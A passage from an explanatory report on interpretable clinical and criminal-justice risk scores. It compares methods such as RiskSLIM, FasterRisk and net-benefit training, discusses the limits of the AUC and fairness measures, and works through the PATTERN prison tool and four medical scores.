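Even when Liu and colleagues ran RiskSLIM for four days on one split of each dataset, its logistic loss remained higher than FasterRisk's on all but two datasets, where the losses were close. They again attribute the difference to FasterRisk's multiplier.

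An analyst could also take the AUC into account by choosing the score in FasterRisk's pool with the highest training or validation AUC, without solving a new program. On the bank data, the score with the lowest training loss had an AUC of 0.779 in training and 0.770 on the test set. The score with the seventh-lowest loss had slightly higher AUCs, 0.781 and 0.772. The gain is tiny, which suggests that minimising logistic loss had already achieved most of the attainable AUC.

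### Does an exact search choose better inputs?

Forward selection keeps every input it adds, whereas an exact search, known as best-subset selection, compares every permitted combination of inputs. For a long time, exact search was too slow for more than about 30 inputs. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used modern integer programming to extend it to hundreds, and in 2016 they reported that it predicted better than both the lasso and forward selection.

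Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated those simulations with noisier data and reached a different conclusion. They generated outcomes from a known formula plus random noise and varied the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance due to the formula divided by the variance due to noise. At a ratio of 1, a perfect model would explain half the variance in the outcome.

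The lasso predicted better than best-subset selection in noisy data, but worse when the signal was strong. With 100 cases and ten inputs, five of them useful, the two methods predicted equally well at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.22, where a perfect model explains 55% of the variation. With 500 cases and 100 inputs, they did so at a ratio of 0.42, where a perfect model explains 30%. Hastie and colleagues consider 20% typical of noisy observational data and 50% rare, so the lasso would predict better in many real problems.

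An exact search is more prone to fitting noise than the lasso. A small change in the data can make the exact search swap one input for another at full weight, while the lasso shrinks doubtful inputs towards zero.

Forward selection and best-subset selection performed about equally well throughout. Forward selection had looked worse in the earlier study because its number of inputs was chosen with a formula instead of separate validation data. It was also much faster. With 500 cases and 100 inputs, forward selection fitted a full range of model sizes in under a second, while best-subset selection took about two hours, even with a three-minute limit on each size.

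The relaxed lasso performed best overall. It averages the lasso's weights with those of an ordinary regression on the same inputs. Validation data determine the mix, so the method shrinks weights more when the data are noisy than when the signal is strong. However, the methods differed little in the share of variation they explained, and Hastie and colleagues recommend methods that are easy to compute.

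These were linear regressions with decimal weights, judged by squared error, not AUC. The lasso also did well partly by keeping many inputs. The published version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020), notes that best-subset and forward selection tend to produce models with fewer inputs. A limit of four questions and 2 points removes the lasso's main advantage, because the lasso can no longer give many inputs a small weight each.

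The simulations still help to explain the 2026 results. If forward selection usually finds inputs about as good as those from an exact search, direct training can gain little from how it chooses inputs. Its advantage should come mostly from fitting the whole-number points jointly, and should shrink as the range of points widens. The difference between M = 1 and M = 2 fits that pattern.

### Choosing a method

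Direct AUC training makes most sense for a checklist that scores each answer +1, −1 or 0 and is used only to rank people. The outcome should not be too rare for a sample of 300. An analyst should compare the result with a FasterRisk score, since no published test shows which would rank people better.

FasterRisk is the better first choice when people will act on the predicted risks, or when the score can use points up to 5. RiskSLIM suits projects that have many fixed requirements and need proof that the score is optimal. For example, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a seizure score that used at most four inputs and met 20 other constraints. Ustun and Rudin found the best such score within 20 minutes. Its AUC was 0.801, compared with 0.819 for an earlier score with six inputs, so the doctors could see how much their restrictions lowered the AUC.

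The bank results suggest that forward selection is a reasonable choice for a large dataset with a rare outcome, provided the analyst rounds several candidate models and checks each one. L1 regularisation works best when a computer calculates the risk and can use many decimal weights, and the relaxed lasso is also worth trying in that setting. The elastic net is the hardest to justify for a very short score, because it tends to keep inputs that repeat one another.

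## What can a high AUC hide, and does optimising net benefit avoid it?

Most of the comparisons so far use the AUC, but two scores with the same AUC can lead to very different decisions. Suppose 20 in every 100 people will have a stroke, and two yes-or-no tests are available.

| Test | People flagged | Strokes caught | Strokes missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0.75 |
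| Broad | 50 | 18 | 2 | 32 | 0.75 |

A clinic with a cheap, safe drug would want the broad test, because false alarms would do little harm, but a surgeon considering a dangerous operation would want the narrow one. Comparing the tests' AUCs would not show which test is better for either use.

*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) argues that the builders of risk tools for prisons, child welfare offices and schools often treat the AUC as proof that a tool is accurate and fair. It objects that the AUC leaves out the threshold in use, the balance between positive and negative cases, statistical uncertainty and differences between groups, and that relying on it hides policy choices. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues) replies that most of these problems arise with any single measure used alone. This answers several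 of the objections, but not the one about thresholds.

### Accuracy, rare outcomes and uncertainty

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues show that a higher AUC need not mean more correct predictions. In one of their examples, a model with an AUC of 0.88 classifies at most eight people in ten correctly, while another with an AUC of 0.84 can classify nine correctly. Baker and colleagues answer that accuracy is a poor standard for judging the AUC, partly because it weights false alarms and missed cases equally. In the stroke example, flagging nobody would be more accurate than using the broad test.

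The charge about class balance is partly right, because estimates of the AUC vary more when one class is small. With 1,000 people and a true AUC of 0.75, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.015 if half of them are positive cases, but 0.041 if only 50 are. Baker and colleagues accept this, but point out that the AUC itself, unlike accuracy, does not depend on the proportion of positive cases. They weaken their case by adding that accuracy has no formula for its confidence interval. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is a proportion, and textbooks give several formulas for that.

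However, because the AUC can stay the same when an outcome becomes rarer, it can hide a rise in the share of flagged people who are false positives. If only 2% of people were going to have a stroke, the narrow test could keep its AUC of 0.75, but it would wrongly flag 98 people for every 12 strokes it caught. Many analysts therefore prefer the precision–recall curve when the outcome is rare. It plots precision, the share of flagged people who are positive cases, against the true positive rate.

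In 2024, Matthew McDermott and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision–recall curve is not generally a better measure for rare outcomes. Correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours adds the same amount to the AUC wherever the pair is in the ranking, but adds more to the precision–recall area if the pair is near the top. This extra weight suits a clinic with 50 places to fill, but not a screening programme that must miss as few cases as possible. It can also favour improvements for whichever group has the outcome more often, since more of that group's members are near the top.

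Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that researchers in the 1980s used statistical tests to compare AUCs, and that later users largely stopped doing so. Baker and colleagues are right that people report other measures just as carelessly. An analyst can fix this by reporting an uncertainty interval.

Adding patients does not always remove the doubt, though. In *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data*, Xu and Tan (2026) examined how well age separates people with heart attacks from people with normal heart traces. With ages grouped into six bands, the AUC was 0.742, counting each tied pair as half. But exact ages could order the tied pairs either way, so the AUC for exact age could be anywhere from 0.666 to 0.818. The same problem affects the AUC of 0.63 that Keogh and colleagues calculated for CHADS2 from three risk bands.

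### PATTERN and the choice of threshold

The AUC covers every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. Baker and colleagues agree that when only one threshold matters, measuring performance there is more natural. They suggest the partial AUC in other cases, because people who treat a score as advice may act at several thresholds, and because a model that works only at one may fail when conditions change. This is sensible, but somebody must first decide which thresholds matter, a decision that developers can postpone if they use the ordinary AUC.

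The American prison tool PATTERN shows what can follow. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to develop a system for assessing federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. PATTERN estimates whether a prisoner will be rearrested or returned to custody after release, with separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. It is a long point score, with fifteen items listed in *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, published by NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers. On the women's sheet, the general and violent totals each give a risk category, and the higher category counts. The table shows the total at which each category starts. A woman is in the minimum category if both her totals are below the start of the low category.

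| Category | Starts at general total | Starts at violent total |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 12 |
| High | 53 | 18 |

A woman with a general total of 9 and a violent total of 1 is in the low category. If she completes her first prison programme, she loses 2 general points and moves to the minimum category. Officials could also move her there by starting the low category at 10 general points instead of 8. That would change the category of every woman with 8 or 9 general points and a violent total of 1 or less, but the AUC of the totals would stay the same.

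Prisoners can earn credits towards early release by working and taking classes, but only those in the low and minimum risk categories are eligible, according to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR. NPR also found arithmetic mistakes that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong category. An AUC calculated from correct totals would not reveal such mistakes.

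When the Justice Department released PATTERN in 2019, Attorney General William Barr said that in designing it the department had tried to make the law's benefits "as widely available as possible without compromising predictive reliability" (Bureau of Prisons, *AG released update on the new Risk and Needs Assessment System*, 2020). That availability depends largely on the cut-offs, and the AUC does not show where to set them.

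The dispute intensified during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to consider moving vulnerable prisoners to home confinement, with the PATTERN score as one of several factors. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* objected that the instruction gave priority only to prisoners in the minimum category, and that PATTERN had not been designed for a health emergency.

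Meanwhile, the bureau had drafted a policy that made the minimum category harder to reach. Gerchick, Buskey and colleagues, who include several of the AUC's critics, wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union that the department had reportedly changed the threshold in secret, so that far fewer people would qualify. But ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus*, which revealed the draft, reports that it was apparently never finalised. The evidence therefore shows that officials considered a stricter cut-off, but not that they used it to decide who went home.

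Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also quote the department's validation reports. The 2019 report used the AUC as its main measure and called PATTERN 15% more predictive than other tools, because its AUC was about 15% higher than their average. Such percentages mean little because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A rise from 0.68 to 0.78, for example, is a 15% increase in the AUC but a 56% increase in its distance from 0.5. By 2021 the department acknowledged that the AUC is less useful for judging a tool as people use it. It has since moved the cut-offs, partly to reduce racial disparities, which supports the claim that cut-offs are matters of policy.

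The critics also infer too much from the AUC. PATTERN's scale for violent reoffending had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 in a sample where 15% of people were rearrested for violence. From this they infer an average error rate of about 7.5%, using Cortes and Mohri's formula, which assumes that every ranking with a given number of errors is equally likely. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the lowest possible error rate at an AUC of 0.775 would be about 14%, compared with 15% from predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence.

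Another figure in their paper makes 7.5% implausible. Of the men whom the violence scale would have labelled high-risk, only 35% were rearrested or returned to custody. Treating the label as a prediction would therefore produce 65 false alarms for every 35 correct warnings, and make more errors than labelling nobody high-risk.

Baker and colleagues' general defence is weakest here. Accuracy and precision have their own faults, but both require a threshold, so an agency that reports them has to show which threshold it chose.

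### Ranking errors between groups

Having nearly the same AUC for different racial groups doesn't make a risk score racially neutral, although a 2020 Justice Department report drew that conclusion about PATTERN. An AUC calculated within each group compares members of that group only with one another, while a prison or a clinic ranks everybody together.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to measure the missing comparisons. It is the probability that a random positive case from one group scores higher than a random negative case from another. Take two groups of four people each, with these totals:

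| | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Group 2 | 5, 7 | 4, 6 |

Within each group, three of the four pairs of positive and negative cases are in the right order, so both AUCs are 0.75. Positive cases from group 2 always outscore negative cases from group 1, which gives an xAUC of 1. But positive cases from group 1 outscore negative cases from group 2 in only one of four pairs, which gives an xAUC of 0.25. The score gives everyone in group 2 two extra points, although half of each group has the outcome. Removing those points would raise the overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.75.

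Kallus and Zhou found a large gap of this kind in the COMPAS data on American defendants. They trained a logistic regression to separate people who reoffended violently from people who did not reoffend. Its AUC was slightly higher among Black defendants (0.737) than among white ones (0.701), which might suggest that it served Black defendants better. Across groups, the picture was different:

| Comparison | Share of pairs in the right order |
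|---|---|
| Black reoffender against white non-reoffender | 81.3% |
| White reoffender against Black non-reoffender | 60.4% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were therefore much more likely to be ranked as riskier than someone of the other race who did. RankBoost, which trains on pairs, produced almost the same gap, 82.7% against 59.9%. Kallus and Zhou nearly closed the gap by transforming one group's scores, which lowered the overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730.

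However, an unbiased score can also have an xAUC gap. Suppose everyone in one group has a true risk of 40% and everyone in another has a true risk of 20%. A score that reports these risks exactly has an xAUC of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling a gap unfair when the groups' outcome rates differ relies on the moral assumption that negative cases from both groups should have similar chances of being misranked.

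Baker and colleagues are right that other common measures also miss differences between groups. They add that a good AUC can help with fairness, because some fairness methods give each group its own threshold and so need a model that works at many thresholds. This is a reason to choose a model partly by its AUC, but it doesn't justify the Justice Department's claim of neutrality.

### Net benefit

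Net benefit brings the threshold and the costs of mistakes into the measure itself. If people receive treatment when their risk is at least *p*, then

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *p* / (1 − *p*)) / (people assessed)

The treatment threshold determines the weight on false positives. A doctor who treats patients with a risk of 10% or more judges that the benefit and harm of treatment balance at exactly 10%. Of ten patients at that risk, on average one needs the treatment and nine don't, so the benefit to the one must equal the total harm to the nine. Each false positive therefore counts for 1/9 of a true positive, whereas at a threshold of 50% the two count equally.

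In the stroke example, the broad test has a net benefit of (18 − 32/9) / 100 = 0.144 at a threshold of 10%. The table also shows the net benefit of the narrow test and of two policies that need no test.

| Who receives treatment | AUC | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged by the narrow test | 0.75 | 0.111 | 0.040 |
| People flagged by the broad test | 0.75 | 0.144 | −0.140 |
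| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.111 | −0.600 |
| No one | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

At a risk threshold of 10%, the narrow test is no better than treating everyone, while using the broad test is equivalent to catching about three more strokes per 100 people with no extra false alarms. At 50%, only the narrow test is better than treating no one.

In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection to the AUC. He showed that the AUC can be read as an average of the loss from errors over many thresholds, with weights that depend on the score being judged. For a well-calibrated score, the weight on each risk threshold is the share of people whose predicted risk equals that threshold.

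The narrow test gives 80 people a risk of 10% and 20 people a risk of 60%, so its AUC puts 80% of the weight on a threshold of 10% and 20% on a threshold of 60%. The broad test gives half the people a risk of 4% and the other half 36%, so its AUC puts equal weight on those two thresholds. Comparing the two AUCs is like assuming that the harm of needless treatment depends on which test led to it. Hand proposed using the same threshold weights for every score.

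The objection matters if people use the AUC to summarise the consequences of decisions. It matters less if they only want to know how often a score ranks a pair correctly, since the AUC measures this in the same way for every score.

### Training a score on net benefit

Chi and Birbil meet Hand's requirement by fixing the thresholds and their weights in advance. Their method, RSS-DNB, looks for the whole-number points that

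maximise Σ ωᵢ × (net benefit at threshold *p*ᵢ) − C₀ × (number of inputs used)

where ωᵢ is the weight on threshold *p*ᵢ. In their main tests, the thresholds are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, all with equal weight. The score has one set of points, but each threshold has its own cut-off total.

The integer program is much like SLIM's, but it needs a yes-or-no variable for each person at each threshold to record whether the person's total reaches the cut-off. With ten thresholds and about 29,000 people in one training set of income data, there are about 290,000 of these variables.

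A further step sets the risk for each range of totals to the observed rate in the training data. If that rate falls outside the range the model predicted, the step first moves the group to a neighbouring range.

One of Chi and Birbil's scores predicts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within two years:

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
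| Share of credit limit in use, up to 1.5 | 10 × the share |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one property loan | −1 |
| Any earlier late payment | +9 |

A 40-year-old who uses half of the credit limit, has nine credit lines and has no property loan or late payments scores 6 points, which corresponds to a risk of 2.8%. One late payment in the past would raise the total to 15 points and the risk to 26.8%. A lender with a 10% risk threshold would look more closely at anyone with 10 points or more.

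### What high net benefit guarantees

Chi and Birbil prove that, on a fixed grid of thresholds, a high average net benefit guarantees a minimum value for a version of the AUC calculated on the same grid. But even a perfect AUC does not guarantee a net benefit above the lowest possible value.

In the stroke example, a perfect score has a net benefit of 0.20 at a threshold of 10%. A score with a net benefit of 0.19 can have missed at most one stroke or raised at most nine false alarms, so its AUC must be at least 0.89. But dividing all the perfect score's risks by 100 puts every patient below the threshold, so the net benefit falls to zero while the AUC stays at 1.

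Recalibrating the risks would fix that score, but poor calibration is not always the problem. If the narrow test gives risks of 10% and 60%, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.75, but at a threshold of 10% using it is no better than treating everyone.

The theorem gives a minimum for Chi and Birbil's grid AUC, not for the ordinary AUC that medical papers report. The grid AUC counts a positive and a negative case in the same risk range as correctly ordered, so a model that gives everyone the same risk has a grid AUC of 1 but an ordinary AUC of 0.5.

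### Tests on eight datasets and on credit records

Chi and Birbil compared RSS-DNB with logistic regression, the lasso, decision trees, SLIM, RiskSLIM and XGBoost, a complex model that adds up many small decision trees. They trained each method on nine-tenths of each of eight public datasets and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. RSS-DNB did not differ significantly from any of these methods in AUC or in average net benefit. But with only eight datasets, the significance test could easily miss a real difference.

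More surprisingly, logistic regression, which minimises logistic loss, had the best average rank for net benefit, ahead of XGBoost and RSS-DNB. The table shows the average net benefit on new cases for four of the datasets.

| Prediction | RSS-DNB | Logistic regression | RiskSLIM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| Malignant breast lesion | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.253 | 0.249 |
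| Heart disease | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.257 | 0.276 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.295 | 0.303 | 0.299 | 0.343 |

Overfitting probably explains the heart disease result. In that dataset of 303 patients, RSS-DNB had a higher net benefit than logistic regression in training (0.359 against 0.332) but a much lower one on new patients. Net benefit counts people on either side of a cut-off, so a few patients near it can change which points look best.

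RSS-DNB was significantly better calibrated than the lasso and XGBoost. But RSS-DNB was the only method in this comparison to which Chi and Birbil applied the extra step that resets the risks. The better calibration may come from that step, which an analyst could add to any score, rather than from training on net benefit.

Within the ten-minute limit, the solver could not prove that RSS-DNB's score was optimal on five of the eight datasets. The remaining optimality gap ranged from 1.1% on the breast lesion data to 85% on the income data. RiskSLIM ran out of time on six datasets, so both methods might have done better with more time.

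One of the reported proofs of optimality also looks doubtful. The solver reportedly found the best score for spam e-mails in four seconds, but SLIM, with the same range of points, reached a higher average net benefit on the training data (0.315 against 0.298). The difference is larger than RSS-DNB's penalty for SLIM's roughly six extra inputs, so either the two programs had different limits or RSS-DNB's score was not optimal.

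Chi and Birbil also tested the methods on the records of 150,000 borrowers, a quarter of which they held back for testing.

| Method | Inputs | AUC | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS-DNB | 4 | 0.841 | 0.0115 |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 0.842 | 0.0116 |
| Lasso | 3 | 0.838 | 0.0116 |
| XGBoost | Not given | 0.839 | 0.0103 |
| RiskSLIM | 4 | 0.814 | 0.0099 |
| Decision tree | Not given | 0.766 | 0.0116 |

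RSS-DNB matched logistic regression with half as many inputs, but the lasso used only three inputs and did almost as well. The decision tree had by far the lowest AUC in the table, yet its net benefit equalled the highest. A lender choosing by AUC would have rejected a model that was just as useful as the best ones at these thresholds. All the figures come from a single split of the data, so small differences between them mean little.

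Training on net benefit also requires a policy choice about which thresholds to use and how to weight them. Weighting thresholds from 0% to 90% equally is hard to defend in most settings. At 90%, a false positive counts nine times as much as a true positive, and no doctor would wait for a 90% risk of stroke before prescribing a safe drug. The spacing of the thresholds can matter too. On the spam data, the simulated annealing version of RSS-DNB had an AUC of 0.919 with thresholds ten percentage points apart, but 0.851 with thresholds five points apart.

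Net benefit also doesn't show which patients the mistakes affect. If all 32 false alarms from the broad stroke test were in patients from one ethnic group, its net benefit at a threshold of 10% would still be 0.144.

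## How much accuracy do transparent scores lose in medicine?

Point scores for seizures, sleep apnoea, deaths in intensive care and cardiogenic shock usually had AUCs about 0.01 to 0.04 below those of models with more inputs.

Transparent scores can lose accuracy for three reasons, which published comparisons often don't separate. The makers of a score may replace a black-box model with the simple sum of a logistic regression, drop most of the inputs, or replace decimal weights with whole numbers. In these four cases, dropping inputs reduced accuracy the most.

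### Seizures: six findings instead of 21

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals use it to find seizures that have no outward signs, but continuous monitoring is expensive, so doctors want to know which patients need it. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) describes 2HELPS2B, a score built for this purpose with RiskSLIM. The data were 5,427 recordings from three American hospitals, and about 13% of the recordings contained a seizure.

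| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |

They used five-fold cross-validation to compare the score with two penalised logistic regressions. This method trains a model on four-fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for testing.

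| Model | Inputs | AUC | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7 |
| Rounded regression under the same limits | Up to 6 | 0.821 | 8.9 |
| Regression without rounding or a limit on inputs | 21 | 0.837 | 2.0 |

Fifteen more inputs and decimal weights together added only 0.018 to the AUC.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) then tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium, one of which had also supplied patients for the original study. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0 points, although seizures were more common in this group, at 22%.

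| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | Under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| New patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

These totals used findings from the whole recording, some of which may have appeared only after a seizure began. Doctors need the prediction earlier, so Struck and colleagues also calculated totals from the first hour alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. The calibration error hardly changed, at 4.2 percentage points. Of the patients with 0 points, 3.1% later had a seizure, compared with 12.0% of those with 1 point and 26.6% of those with 2 or more. The recommended minimum monitoring times are 1 hour for 0 points, 12 hours for 1 point and 24 hours for 2 or more.

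At least one hospital system, the University of Texas Medical Branch, has adopted the score, adding it to its EEG reports in January 2025. In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that monitoring time for low-risk patients fell by 22.5%. That figure matches the drop from December to February, the month with the shortest average. Across all patients with 2 points or fewer, their figures imply a fall of about 15%, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours. The study had no comparison group. Patients with 0 points still had 16.4 hours of monitoring on average instead of the recommended one hour, so doctors only partly followed the score.

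### Sleep apnoea: a score from one hospital

In obstructive sleep apnoea, a person's airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Ustun, Westover and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical prediction models for sleep apnea*, used SLIM to predict it in 1,922 patients at the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital. Overnight tests had found apnoea in 77% of them. One of the scores predicts apnoea for anyone with at least 2 points:

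| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | +4 |
| High blood pressure | +4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | +2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | +2 (in addition) |
| Female | −6 |

A man needs only one of the first three risk factors. A woman of 60 or over with high blood pressure has 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, which is also enough. When Ustun and colleagues put the rule into words, they overlook this case and write that a woman must also have a body mass index of at least 40. The score is short enough that a reader can find a mistake like this with a few seconds of arithmetic.

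In ten-fold cross-validation, the SLIM score identified 61.6% of patients with apnoea and wrongly flagged 20.8% of those without it. Calibration does not apply to SLIM scores.

Ustun and colleagues trained 19 scores, each with a different limit on false alarms, and combined their results into one ROC curve to obtain an AUC. The AUC therefore describes all 19 scores together, while a clinic that adopts one score operates at a single point on the curve. The table compares scores that use at most ten inputs with ridge regression, a logistic regression that penalises squared weights and keeps every input.

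| Inputs on offer | SLIM | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.785 | 0.804 |
| 17 that health records could supply, such as age and diagnoses | 0.775 | 0.785 |
| 14 sleep-related symptoms and habits | 0.670 | 0.692 |

Simplifying the model lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02, whereas relying on symptoms instead of medical records lowered it by about 0.10. Restricting the weights to whole numbers seems to have reduced accuracy by almost nothing. A ten-input SLIM score detected 64.2% of patients with apnoea at a false positive rate of 23.0%, and a nine-input lasso model with decimal weights detected 63.7% at 22.3%.

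Ustun and colleagues did not test their scores at another hospital or report any use in patient care. *Efficient Screening in Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Sequential Machine Learning Models* describes a later model that averages many decision trees and uses age, sex, body mass index, high blood pressure and snoring. Its AUC is 0.86, but it only distinguishes patients with apnoea from patients with insomnia, so the higher AUC isn't evidence that a black box does the original task better.

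### Deaths in intensive care: longer scores

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) built longer scores to predict which patients would die in hospital. Its method, GroupFasterRisk, is a version of FasterRisk that can limit the number of measurements as well as the number of cut-offs. A score can then split age into five bands and still count it as one measurement.

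They trained their scores on 30,238 patients from one Boston hospital and tested them on roughly 100,000 patients in eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals. The table compares the new scores with three that hospitals already use: OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IVa. The Boston figures for the new scores come from cross-validation.

| Score | Inputs | AUC in Boston | AUC in eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
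| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | Not available | 0.873 |

On the eICU patients, the 15-input score came within 0.014 of APACHE IVa's AUC with about a tenth of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues could not calculate APACHE IVa for the Boston patients because the records lacked the diagnosis on admission. Among eICU patients with heart failure, however, the 15-input score did worse than SAPS II, with an AUC of 0.766 compared with 0.770.

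The new scores were also better calibrated. In eICU, the number of deaths was within 5% of the 15-input score's prediction for both men and women. SAPS II predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, and APACHE IVa predicted almost a quarter more than occurred. Much of this overprediction is probably due to the older scores' age, and refitting their risks could correct it.

Zhu and colleagues also trained several black-box models on the Boston data. Random forests had the highest AUC, but they used about a million parameters, while the point scores used at most 82. Zhu and colleagues describe the performance as comparable.

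Even so, these scores are much harder to add up than CHADS2. The 15-input version has about 50 numbers. It gives 13 points to a patient over 80 and 9 to one on a ventilator, and a total of 67 means a 50% risk of death. A doctor can check every step but would probably leave the sum to a computer. Zhu and colleagues do not report any hospital adopting the scores.

### Cardiogenic shock: one point for each of six facts

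In cardiogenic shock, the heart cannot pump enough blood to the organs. Yamga, Mantena and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized Risk Score to Predict Mortality in Patients With Cardiogenic Shock*, used RiskSLIM to build a checklist named BOS,MA2. It gives one point for each of these facts from the first 24 hours in a cardiac intensive care unit:

- high urea nitrogen in the blood, a sign of poor kidney function
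- oxygen saturation below 88%
- systolic blood pressure below 80
- use of a ventilator
- age of 60 or over
- a high anion gap, a sign of excess acid in the blood.

The predicted risk of death in hospital ranges from 0.5% at 0 points to 70.2% at 6 points. Yamga and colleagues trained the score on 8,815 eICU patients and tested it on 2,237 from the Boston hospital, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues did. Yamga and colleagues also included a regression with the same six inputs in their comparison, so the effect of dropping inputs can be separated from the effect of using whole numbers.

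| Model | AUC in Boston | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression, 51 inputs | 0.80 | Above 2.6 |
| Penalised regression, same six inputs | 0.76 | Above 2.6 |
| BOS,MA2 | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| OASIS | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| SOFA, a general intensive-care score | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| CardShock, an older score for cardiogenic shock | 0.66 | 11.4 |

Cutting the inputs from 51 to six lowered the AUC by 0.04, and replacing decimal weights with single points lowered it no further. If the six-input regression used the same yes-or-no cut-offs as the checklist, the 0.04 also includes the loss from treating blood pressures of 79 and 40 the same.

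Moving to a new hospital seems to have reduced accuracy more than simplicity did. The AUC of BOS,MA2 was 0.83 on its training data and 0.07 lower in Boston. SOFA, which was not fitted to either dataset, fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. Most of the drop in BOS,MA2 therefore probably occurred because its points suited the hospitals they came from, not because the Boston patients were harder to rank.

The patients were also a broader group than the score's name suggests. Yamga and colleagues selected patients in a cardiac unit who had signs of poor blood flow, and only 305 of the 2,237 Boston patients had a heart problem recorded as their main reason for admission. The AUC among those 305 was 0.78.

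The study reports no adoption of its score. *Cardiac Failure and Cardiogenic Shock*, a medical review, calls another point score, IABP-SHOCK II, the most widely acknowledged for patients with evident shock. It attributes this to the score's simple, routinely collected inputs and its origin in a large trial. Yamga and colleagues list the score's AUC in external validation as 0.73, so doctors' familiarity with a score may depend on more than its accuracy.

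### Black boxes against logistic regression

Only the sleep-apnoea and intensive-care studies included black-box models, so the wider literature is a better guide to how much accuracy doctors lose by using logistic regression. The best-known evidence is a 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which compared machine learning with logistic regression across many clinical prediction studies.

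*COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, a published debate between the two approaches, summarises the findings. The average AUC did not differ in comparisons with a low risk of bias, but machine learning did better in those with a high risk. The second result is more naturally read as a warning about weak studies than as a potential advantage of machine learning, which is how the debate presents it. A complex model will look better than it is if a team tunes it on the patients later used for testing, or gives it inputs that the regression never receives.

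The review could not compare calibration because too few studies reported it properly. An average AUC difference of zero also doesn't rule out large differences on individual tasks.

*Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found similar weaknesses in cancer research, including samples too small for the models. It notes that reviews of regression-based cancer models found many of the same faults. It also cites another review in which machine learning hardly improved predictions of five-year survival from breast cancer.

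Most of this evidence is no longer recent, since the four clinical scores date from 2016 to 2023 and the review from 2019. Newer results on tables of patient data have not overturned it. In Chi and Birbil's 2026 tests, XGBoost barely outperformed logistic regression on heart disease and breast lesions.

Newer models have more clearly changed which inputs are used. For example, part of AgentScore's advantage over RiskSLIM and FasterRisk may come from the new inputs it creates. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise call for shifting attention from the choice of model to the quality of the data.

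The small accuracy losses in the four clinical studies apply to information that somebody had already put into a table. None of the studies tested a model that reads raw EEG traces, scans or doctors' notes.

### Which simplification costs the most?

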